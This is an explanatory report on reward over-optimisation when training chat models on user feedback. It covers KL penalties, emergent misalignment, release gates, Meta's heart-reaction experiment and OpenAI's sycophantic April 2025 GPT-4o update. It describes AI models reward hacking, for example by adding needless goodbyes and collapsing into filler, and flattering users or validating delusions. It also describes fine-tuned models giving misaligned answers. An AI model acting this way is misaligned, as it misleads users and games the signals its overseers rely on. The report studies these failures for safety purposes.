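The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $a$ reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ how much the reward model's errors reduce it later. The true reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats and is back to its starting value at 25. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they could withstand more optimisation. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to about 6 nats, correctly predicted results up to about 10.

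They also tested whether a KL penalty improved reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the small model's score but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Training settled at a smaller divergence, much as if they had stopped it early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the important choice is where to stop, and a developer can find that point only by checking the replies against something better than the reward model.

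The gold model is also a limitation, because it defines what counts as good. If real users prefer flattery, they rate it highly, and a curve based on those ratings might never turn down. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and the ratings it was trained on, not the gap between those ratings and what helps people.

If a company covers the distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of retraining and trains a new reward model on fresh ratings before each one, the predicted gold reward is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single round. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances add up. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that misjudges users, but they would repeat any preference for flattery that users have.

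The amount of feedback matters as well. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than guessing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

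where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ replies lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A policy that may move $K$ nats can pick out roughly the best reply in $e^K$. But $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ replies, so beyond a certain point extra distance brings no further true gain and leaves more room to exploit errors. Ten times as much feedback supports only about $\log 10$, or 2.3, more nats.

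The formula explained at least 94% of the variation in peak reward in every test, although plain $\log M$ did almost as well with the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues did not use human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a new policy. Their theory also includes the share of rated replies that are relevant to a new prompt, which a company would struggle to estimate. The theory gives a good reason to keep $K$ small when feedback is scarce, but not a specific value for it.

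Some developers have recently dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two successes in training models to reason, one of which used rule-based rewards. A program can check a sum far more reliably than a reward model can predict satisfaction, so such successes are weak evidence for dropping the penalty when training on user reactions. The paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad reward without fixing the reward.

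### Rare replies with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping the KL divergence tiny can give no protection against a reward model's errors if those errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, so extreme values, though rare, are more common than in a bell curve.

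Suppose a reply from the reference model has a $1/t^2$ chance of scoring above $t$, so that one reply in a million scores above 1,000. A new policy could produce such replies 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produced replies scoring above 10,000 one time in a thousand, the average would still rise by more than 10 points, but the divergence would be only 0.01 nats. With even rarer, higher-scoring replies, the policy could reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the high scores come from errors, users gain nothing.

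The proof assumes that true usefulness is light-tailed and that the measured reward has no upper limit. It shows that such policies exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed $\beta$ is more likely to increase both reward and divergence. They worry more about developers holding the divergence near a target, because a policy could then keep gaining reward by making its few exploits more extreme.

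They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness itself is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the optimal policy becomes arbitrarily useful as $\beta$ shrinks. Independence is a strong assumption. Flattery violates it if flattering letters also tend to be less frank, since the same feature then raises the score and lowers the quality. This kind of dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even if their reward models had light tails.

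Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If 1% of replies had used the highest-scoring text they found, the KL divergence would have risen by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03 points, a very small gain for that much divergence. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

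A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. For example, a reward model that predicts the probability of a thumbs-up cannot give a score above 1. Bounding has a drawback where the real stakes are extreme, since capping a trading program's rewards would remove its incentive to avoid ruinous losses. For an assistant trained on thumbs ratings, the more likely danger is a small error repeated across many replies, such as the one-point advantage for flattery.

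### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Developers usually measure the penalty on the prompts they train on, but the side effects of training can appear on other prompts.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They asked it eight unrelated open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model never gave a misaligned (harmful or malicious) answer, but the fine-tuned model did so about 20% of the time. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and first reported it in February 2025.

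The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The misaligned answers therefore depended on both the code and the apparent intent behind it. Stopping training early would not have been an easy remedy, because in a smaller open model the coding skill and the misaligned answers developed on different schedules but no clear stopping point separated them.

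Other researchers have found the same effect with different data and newer models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance led to misaligned answers on other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying for feedback training because users may well approve of advice whose faults they cannot see. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with four model families, and alignment scores fell in all of them.

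The data in these experiments was far worse than ordinary user feedback. Most of it was synthetic, and every example in the original dataset was bad. Betley and colleagues cite a later result in which at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. A few approved mistakes among Sorrel's monthly records probably wouldn't have that effect. The experiments show that side effects can reach unrelated prompts, but they don't measure how often feedback training causes them.

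A penalty measured only on the training prompts can still help. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. Adding a KL penalty on the same data cut misaligned answers to general questions by just over 90% for each dataset. With the legal advice, the rate fell from 25% to 2%.

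In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifts a model's internal activity in overlapping directions for training prompts and unrelated ones. Restraining the model's answers to the training prompts may therefore limit the shift on unrelated prompts too.

The penalty also made the model learn less from the data. With the penalty, the rate of misaligned answers to new coding questions fell from 52% to 26%. Learning less is helpful when the data teaches bad behavior, but the penalty can also hinder useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the usual symbols had new meanings. Ordinary training reached 30–38% accuracy on its three harder levels, while training with the penalty stayed at 0 or 1%. The penalty did no harm on reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Most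 of these scores came from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which misalignment spread after a little training without the penalty. If a company updates its assistant every month, one update trained without the penalty might therefore undo the protection from several earlier updates that used it.

### Training on unrelated prompts as well

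One remedy is to measure and penalise change on a broad set of prompts. Kaczér and colleagues tested a similar method. They had the original model answer ordinary requests from a general dataset, then mixed the answers into the harmful training data, adding 5% to its size. Averaged over the four datasets, misaligned answers to general questions fell by 90%, about as much as with the KL penalty. Unlike the penalty, the mixture barely reduced the model's ability to learn the narrow task.

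Training on the old model's answers is mathematically close to a KL penalty with the two models swapped, because it reduces $D(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ on the general prompts. The penalty for dropping an old habit grows without limit as the habit's probability under the new model approaches zero. This training would protect Sorrel's occasional reminder about a deadline much better, provided that the general prompts included letters with deadlines.

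Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by selecting answers to which a normal model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and removing refusals. Adding 5% of this data cut general misalignment by about 94%. Mixing in other data does not always prevent misalignment, however. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts harmful advice and general chat. Five showed negligible emergent misalignment, but the sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

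Measuring change on a broad set also takes enough prompts of each kind. If an update changes behaviour on 1% of requests, a random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of including none of them. Even with a large sample, evaluators should measure the change separately for each type of request.

A broad prompt set may also miss the relevant behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 fine-tuned models on Betley and colleagues' questions and on a profile of eight behaviours. Two training datasets produced a score of zero on Betley's questions, although one had shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the other had shifted deception by 0.31. KL divergence on the same prompts might show that a model had changed, but engineers would still have to read its replies to find out how.

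### Limiting the size of the update

Developers can also limit how much the model's weights change, for example by training only a small adapter. But Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training even the simplest possible adapter produced emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues report a possible explanation from other researchers, that general misalignment can require a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one narrow area. If so, a tight limit on the size of the update could favour general misalignment over narrow misalignment.

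Limiting changes in a model's internal activity did no better. Kaczér and colleagues penalised the distance between the old and new activity on the training examples. The penalty had almost no effect on misalignment in three of the four datasets and only a slight effect in the fourth.

Limits on training steps look more promising against reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient, which determines how the weights change at each step. The gradient penalty generally gave better results, especially with weak reward models. Periodically resetting the reference model while keeping the KL penalty worked slightly better when the reward model was strong. But resets also allow the kind of accumulation that raised Sorrel's flattery from 10% to 86%.

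### Separate limits for separate behaviours

Instead of limiting change in general, a developer can name behaviours that an update must preserve. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out the usual form of the problem. Training maximises one main reward, with a KL penalty, while the average score for each other objective must reach a minimum:

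$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_j(x,y)] \ge b_j \quad \text{for every objective } j.$$

Sorrel's company might train for approval while requiring minimum scores for accuracy and for following legal templates. Training can raise the penalty for a score that is below its minimum and lower it for one that passes, as in Kachuee and Lee's router.

A limit on accuracy constrains accuracy directly, which KL divergence cannot do because it measures how much the wording has changed. But each score normally comes from another reward model, which has its own errors, and an accuracy limit may miss flattery because a flattering letter can be perfectly accurate. A cap on flattery could also fail if it applied only to the average. With flattery at 86% in job applications and 10% elsewhere, the overall rate is 10.8%, which would pass a 15% cap.

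Another method sets a target reward and keeps the model as close as possible to the reference while reaching it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to choose the target. Researchers first train without a KL penalty and compare the resulting scores with a gold model's to find the level at which further reward stops helping. They then train only to that level. This directly addresses the peak that Gao and colleagues found, but a company without a gold model would need new human judgements to set the target, and again whenever it changed its reward model.

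### Requiring evidence before accepting an update

A model trained towards a limit can still miss it, as Alexa's router showed. Seldonian algorithms, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) helped to introduce, approve a model only if there is statistical evidence that it meets the limit. The user chooses the limit and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of wrongly approving a model that breaks it.

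*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this to language models. The program divides its data into two parts and uses one to select a candidate model. It uses the other to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour that should hold with probability $1-\delta$. If this bound exceeds the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

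Suppose Sorrel's company wants at most 5% of letters to contain a harmful error, with $\delta = 0.05$. In a test of 1,000 letters, 40 contain one. A standard inequality for averages, Hoeffding's, gives the upper bound

$$0.04 + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/0.05)}{2\times 1000}} \approx 0.079.$$

The company must reject the candidate, even though its measured error rate is below 5%. If it had the same rate in 20,000 letters, the upper bound would be 4.9% and the candidate would pass. Tighter inequalities need fewer letters, but measuring rare harms always takes a lot of data. Withholding a model when there is too little evidence can therefore block good updates as well as bad ones.

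The guarantee covers the chosen limit on requests like those in the test data. It doesn't cover behaviour that nobody measured or users whose requests have changed. It also applies to each release separately. If a company tested twelve unsafe candidates in a year, each with a 5% chance of passing, it would have a 46% chance of approving at least one.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained. A company that builds its assistant on another developer's model could still test each new version in the same way. If a version failed, the company would have to keep the previous version or wait for the developer to supply a better one.

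## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to earn more heart emoji from users of its chatbot, Meta AI. The researchers limited the influence of hearts by giving them a small weight alongside helpfulness and safety. They also proposed using the same predictor of hearts to train new versions and to decide which ones to release. In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but it also began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving.

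### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI could press and hold a reply to attach a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, but the chatbot was used enough that this still gave plenty of examples. Hearts were also easy to interpret as approval and were linked to retention (whether people kept using the product).

Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how many prompts they had sent and how many images they had requested. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

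This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because someone who likes the chatbot on the first day may both give hearts and return. A ten-point increase is also huge when the average is 0.1%. Even if hearts did make people stay, and the ratio means the share of replies with a heart, raising that share from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, since $1.08^{0.028/10} \approx 1.0002$.

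### Predicting a heart

The researchers assembled a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label for whether the user had given the reply a heart. To provide enough positive examples for training, they made sure that 100,000 of the replies had hearts, about a hundred times the natural share. They trained a small, 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the label. The extra hearts inflate its predictions, so its scores are better for comparing replies than for estimating how likely a user is to give one a heart.

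In tests on later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart higher than a reply without one about 85% of the time. But the two replies came from different conversations, so the model could have succeeded partly by recognising cheerful users or popular subjects. To see whether such data can teach a model to compare two replies to the same prompt, the researchers took a public dataset of paired replies and kept only one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on the single replies was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. This is reassuring about the method, but the labels in that dataset came from people comparing replies directly, while a heart also depends on the user and the subject of the conversation.

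The heart model favoured warm, encouraging replies and farewells. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers left the data mostly unfiltered and used a separate safety reward to counteract it.

### The same score as a release gate

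A live test needs a lot of traffic to measure something as rare as a heart. A reward model can score a new version before any user sees it, so it could screen versions before release. Han and colleagues tested this on ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model. They averaged the heart model's scores for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block any version that would reduce hearts, provided that it also tested helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

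Ten versions are a small sample. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta also removed the numbers from the published chart, so readers cannot tell whether one or two large changes account for most of the agreement.

More importantly, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts. Their scores differed because of other changes to the model, and training had not pushed them toward replies that the heart model overrated. The correlation is good evidence for using the score to screen versions like these, but much weaker evidence for using it on a version trained to raise that score.

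### Limiting the weight on hearts

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. A KL penalty discouraged all three from moving far from the starting model.

The weights were a looser control than they may appear, because each of the three reward models scored only replies to its own set of prompts. If the model said an unnecessary goodbye in response to a prompt from the heart set, the helpfulness reward model did not score that reply. Helpfulness training could discourage the habit only indirectly, through other prompts.

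Training used best-of-n sampling: the model generated four replies to each prompt and learned from the winner. A reply can win only if it is among the four, so it can be at most four times as common among the winners as it was before. But repeating the process can multiply the effect, and training ran for about 10,000 steps. Han and colleagues do not report the strength of the KL penalty or how far the models finally moved. The weights limited how much hearts counted relative to the other goals, but set no known limit on how much the models' behaviour could change.

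### What the live test found

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart-model score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
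| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because adding the same constant to every score would change them without changing which reply scores higher. The differences between scores are more informative, because in this type of reward model, a reply that scores $d$ points higher than another should win a comparison with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The baseline's average is 0.07 points higher than the moderate version's, which corresponds to the baseline winning about 52% of comparisons. Its 0.25-point lead over the aggressive version corresponds to 56%.

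The rate of safety violations, measured on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The evidence for the moderate version's gain is weak. The published confidence intervals assume exactly a million prompts per version, which would yield about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the moderate version. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1097+1000}$, or about 46 hearts, so the 95% interval is $97 \pm 90$ hearts, a gain of 0.7% to 18.7%. The aggressive version's interval is 18.7% to 37.4%. An 80% chance of detecting a 9.7% gain would require about 1.75 million prompts per version, and detecting a 2% loss would require about 39 million.

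Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomised users, and someone who gives one heart is likely to give another. If this raised the variance by just 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of only about 0.02 between the same person's reactions would raise it that much. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times larger.

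### The "bye" hack

Han and colleagues print examples in which a user repeatedly types gibberish and the aggressive version says goodbye each time. An example from an earlier comparison of the moderate version with the baseline shows a greeting answered with "It was nice chatting with you." Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

In the training data, people often gave hearts when a conversation was ending, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. A heart at that point may express thanks for the whole conversation, but the heart model credited the farewell, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often.

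The word "bye" accounts for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If replies containing it were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest may have come from the more cheerful tone, which the researchers describe as the most visible change.

Shorter conversations could also have contributed. Meta measured hearts per prompt, and a chatbot can raise that rate by ending conversations sooner. For example, if users give ten hearts across 1,000 conversations of ten replies each, the rate is 0.1%. If the average conversation shrinks to 7.8 replies and users still give ten hearts, the rate rises by 28%, to 0.128%. The paper doesn't report whether conversations became shorter. It also gives no retention figures from the live test, although retention was one reason Meta chose hearts.

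*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes this as a general problem with A/B tests of language models. Each reply influences what the user asks next, so a model can improve its score by steering users towards prompts it handles well, without answering any given prompt better. Randomising users makes the groups comparable at the start but doesn't keep their later prompts comparable.

### Whether the gate still works after training

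The heart model's score ranked Meta's three versions in the same order as the hearts they received. The score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Three versions are too few to establish a new correlation, but there is no sign here that the score had stopped predicting hearts.

A gate that checked for lost hearts would have failed anyway, because unnecessary farewells raised the predicted hearts and may have raised the real ones too. Training also pushed directly towards a higher score, so the model was almost certain to pass. A gate can add information only if it measures something that training did not optimise. However, the helpfulness score fell sharply for the aggressive version, even though it was also part of the training reward.

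Training can also stop a reward model's score from predicting what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testers, it did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%.

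Meta then began to treat an unusually high score as a warning and aimed to keep this win rate below 65%. The exact threshold is uncertain because it rests largely on one failure. But an upper limit can catch over-optimisation that a minimum score would let through.

Reward models also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on comparisons collected up to September 2024. It matched 72.5% of the annotators' choices in that month's data, but only 57.5% in December's. A correlation measured on old versions may therefore weaken even if nobody trains a model to raise the score.

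Using a separate model as the gate helps only partly. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. One model supplied the reward, and a second, trained independently, predicted whether users would return after simulated conversations. The second model's predictions matched the direction of change in past live tests in 86% of the comparisons where both showed a significant difference.

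One training method produced a chatbot whose replies collapsed into a repeated filler token. The independent model, which had not been trained on anything close to such replies, still predicted a seven-point rise in retention, close to its prediction for the best method. Simulated users complained more and wrote much shorter messages, but the researchers identified the fault by reading the conversations.

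### Whether the moderate weight was safe

The practical remedy Han and colleagues defend is to train several versions with different weights and keep one that gains hearts without obvious side effects. They reported visible hacking in the aggressive version but not in the moderate one, which they considered a healthy balance. The smaller weight did reduce the damage in their trial, since the moderate version lost less helpfulness and did not get stuck repeating farewells.

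But whether a hack is visible depends on what someone looks for. The researchers had checked reply length, a well-known way to exploit reward models, and found that it changed by no more than 2%. They discovered the farewells by reading outputs, which they acknowledge does not scale. If nobody has noticed a hack, a sweep over weights cannot show which setting is safe from it.

The moderate version had much of the same problem. Its rate of "bye" was nearly three times the baseline's, about 60% of the increase seen in the aggressive version. Follow-up questions fell by about half, roughly as much as in the aggressive version. If that drop was undesirable, reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 did not fix it.

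Once someone knows to count farewells, the test is easy to run. In a sample of 10,000 replies, the baseline would contain about 72 farewells and the moderate version about 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Meta could therefore have added a limit on farewells to its regression gate and checked it without a live test.

Moderate updates could also add up, as Sorrel's flattery did. If three updates in a row each multiplied the odds of "bye" by as much as this one did, about 14% of replies would contain a farewell. Training prompts taken from users' logs could add to the effect. Nie and colleagues removed emoji from the text their reward model scored, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in its training prompts. Prompts from conversations with a version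 that often said goodbye could teach its successor to do the same.

### Rewarding hearts only for helpful replies

Han and colleagues suggest that future work reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. The helpfulness model would probably give a farewell a high score if the user was leaving and a low score if the user had just said hello. Both models would have to score the same reply, which they did not do in the original training.

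A related approach is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. Suppose an unnecessary farewell scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for hearts, while a useful answer scores 0.7 and 0.4. Adding the scores favours the farewell, by 1.2 to 1.1, but multiplying them favours the useful answer, by 0.28 to 0.20.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, used multiplication to train a search assistant for the Chinese social platform RedNote. They combined scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$ for basic requirements, such as factual grounding and correct format, into one factor:

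$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}.$$

They multiplied $B$ by a weighted average of scores for qualities such as conciseness and relevance. The small constant $\delta$ keeps training stable when a score is zero, but it softens the penalty. With three requirements and $\delta = 0.01$, a reply that completely fails one and fully meets the others keeps about 21% of its reward.

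In live tests, the new assistant reduced repeated searches by 2.81% compared with the previous system. This result covers the whole redesign, so it doesn't show how much the multiplication contributed. The rewards came from rules and language-model judges rather than hearts. Wu and colleagues updated a judge only after the new version did no worse than the old one on a fixed set of examples and ran stably alongside the live system.

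A conditional reward works only if the helpfulness model detects the fault. The repeated farewells were most common when the prompt was unclear, which is also when helpfulness is hardest to judge. Among replies that pass the helpfulness test, the reward would still favour those that earn hearts, including flattering ones.

Meta was more cautious in its later work on chat characters. Nie and colleagues tried predictors of five user signals, including hearts, and kept only those for a thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation. They used these two to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They had found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and that predictors could score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.

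With a mental-health chatbot, Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference between choosing replies and training directly on a reward. When they used a combination of 26 predicted user behaviours to choose among existing replies, simulated users agreed with the chatbot more and gained more insights. Reinforcement learning on the same combination reversed both effects and lengthened replies from 116 to 253 words while adding little useful content. The researchers instead released a version trained on pairs of its own replies that the combination had ranked. Over three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group, this version raised the share who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points. Unlike Meta's heart experiment, this test measured whether people came back, although returning does not by itself show that they felt better.

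## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with real users, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

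### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts of the incident. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation.

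OpenAI published a second, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It acknowledges that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Staff monitored the new version for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that it was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

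The rollback reversed only the latest increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

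Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not tie these cases to particular versions, and HH was in general use for less than a week, so the cases do not measure the harm from this update alone.

### What the tests measured

An update to GPT-4o usually combined many small changes to its training. Engineers tested the changes separately, merged them into one model and then put that model through several kinds of review.

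OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that test skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The new version's results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In its account, OpenAI does not state what score would have stopped a release. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company created many candidates and kept only the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A poor score could therefore eliminate a version before any user saw it.

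Experts on the staff also talked to each new model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and judged whether the model felt helpful and respectful. Some testers said the new version felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Their opinions informed the decision, but they had no formal power to block the release.

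Safety evaluations could block the update, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to help cause direct harm. Sycophancy mainly harms ordinary users who ask for advice in good faith. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but mainly used them to track progress.

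Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. HH stood out among the candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI describes no pass mark for this test either, but says it released the update because of the positive signals from these users.

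### How changes that look harmless can combine

OpenAI says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. They included better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

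A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the reference version of Sorrel flatters the user in 10% of letters, and the main reward model scores a flattering letter 0.30 points below a plain one. The company plans three changes, each of which would raise a flattering letter's relative score by 0.12. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$, gives these rates of flattery, where $\Delta$ is the flattering letter's total advantage over a plain one.

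| Changes applied | Advantage of flattery, $\Delta$ | Letters with flattery |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.6% |
| One | −0.18 | 1.8% |
| Two | −0.06 | 5.7% |
| Three | +0.06 | 16.8% |

Each change alone adds just over one percentage point, which a reviewer might well accept. Adding up the three increases would predict a rate of about 4%, but together the changes produce 17%. Once the third change is added to the other two, flattery raises the reward overall, so training pushes its rate above the reference rate of 10% instead of below it. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and some of its changes probably worked in other ways. For example, it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

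Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. Engineers could instead add them one at a time and compare each of the ten resulting versions with the original.

OpenAI evaluated the merged model, but its tests did not measure sycophancy. A test for sycophancy could have caught the combined effect even though nobody had predicted it. Testing every combination for maths and coding, however thoroughly, would have missed the problem.

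OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and neither account includes an experiment that removes the changes one by one. In the first account, OpenAI emphasized that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, while in the second it attributed the problem to several changes. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

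It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's second account, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way before, despite collecting them for years. But in its first account, OpenAI describes such ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. If GG was already sycophantic without the new reward, that reward can explain the increase in April but not all of the sycophancy.

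### The decision to release

OpenAI released the update because its test results were favourable, even though some testers had raised a vague objection. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, since testers often dislike a new tone simply because it is unfamiliar, and a company that stopped every update somebody disliked would release very little.

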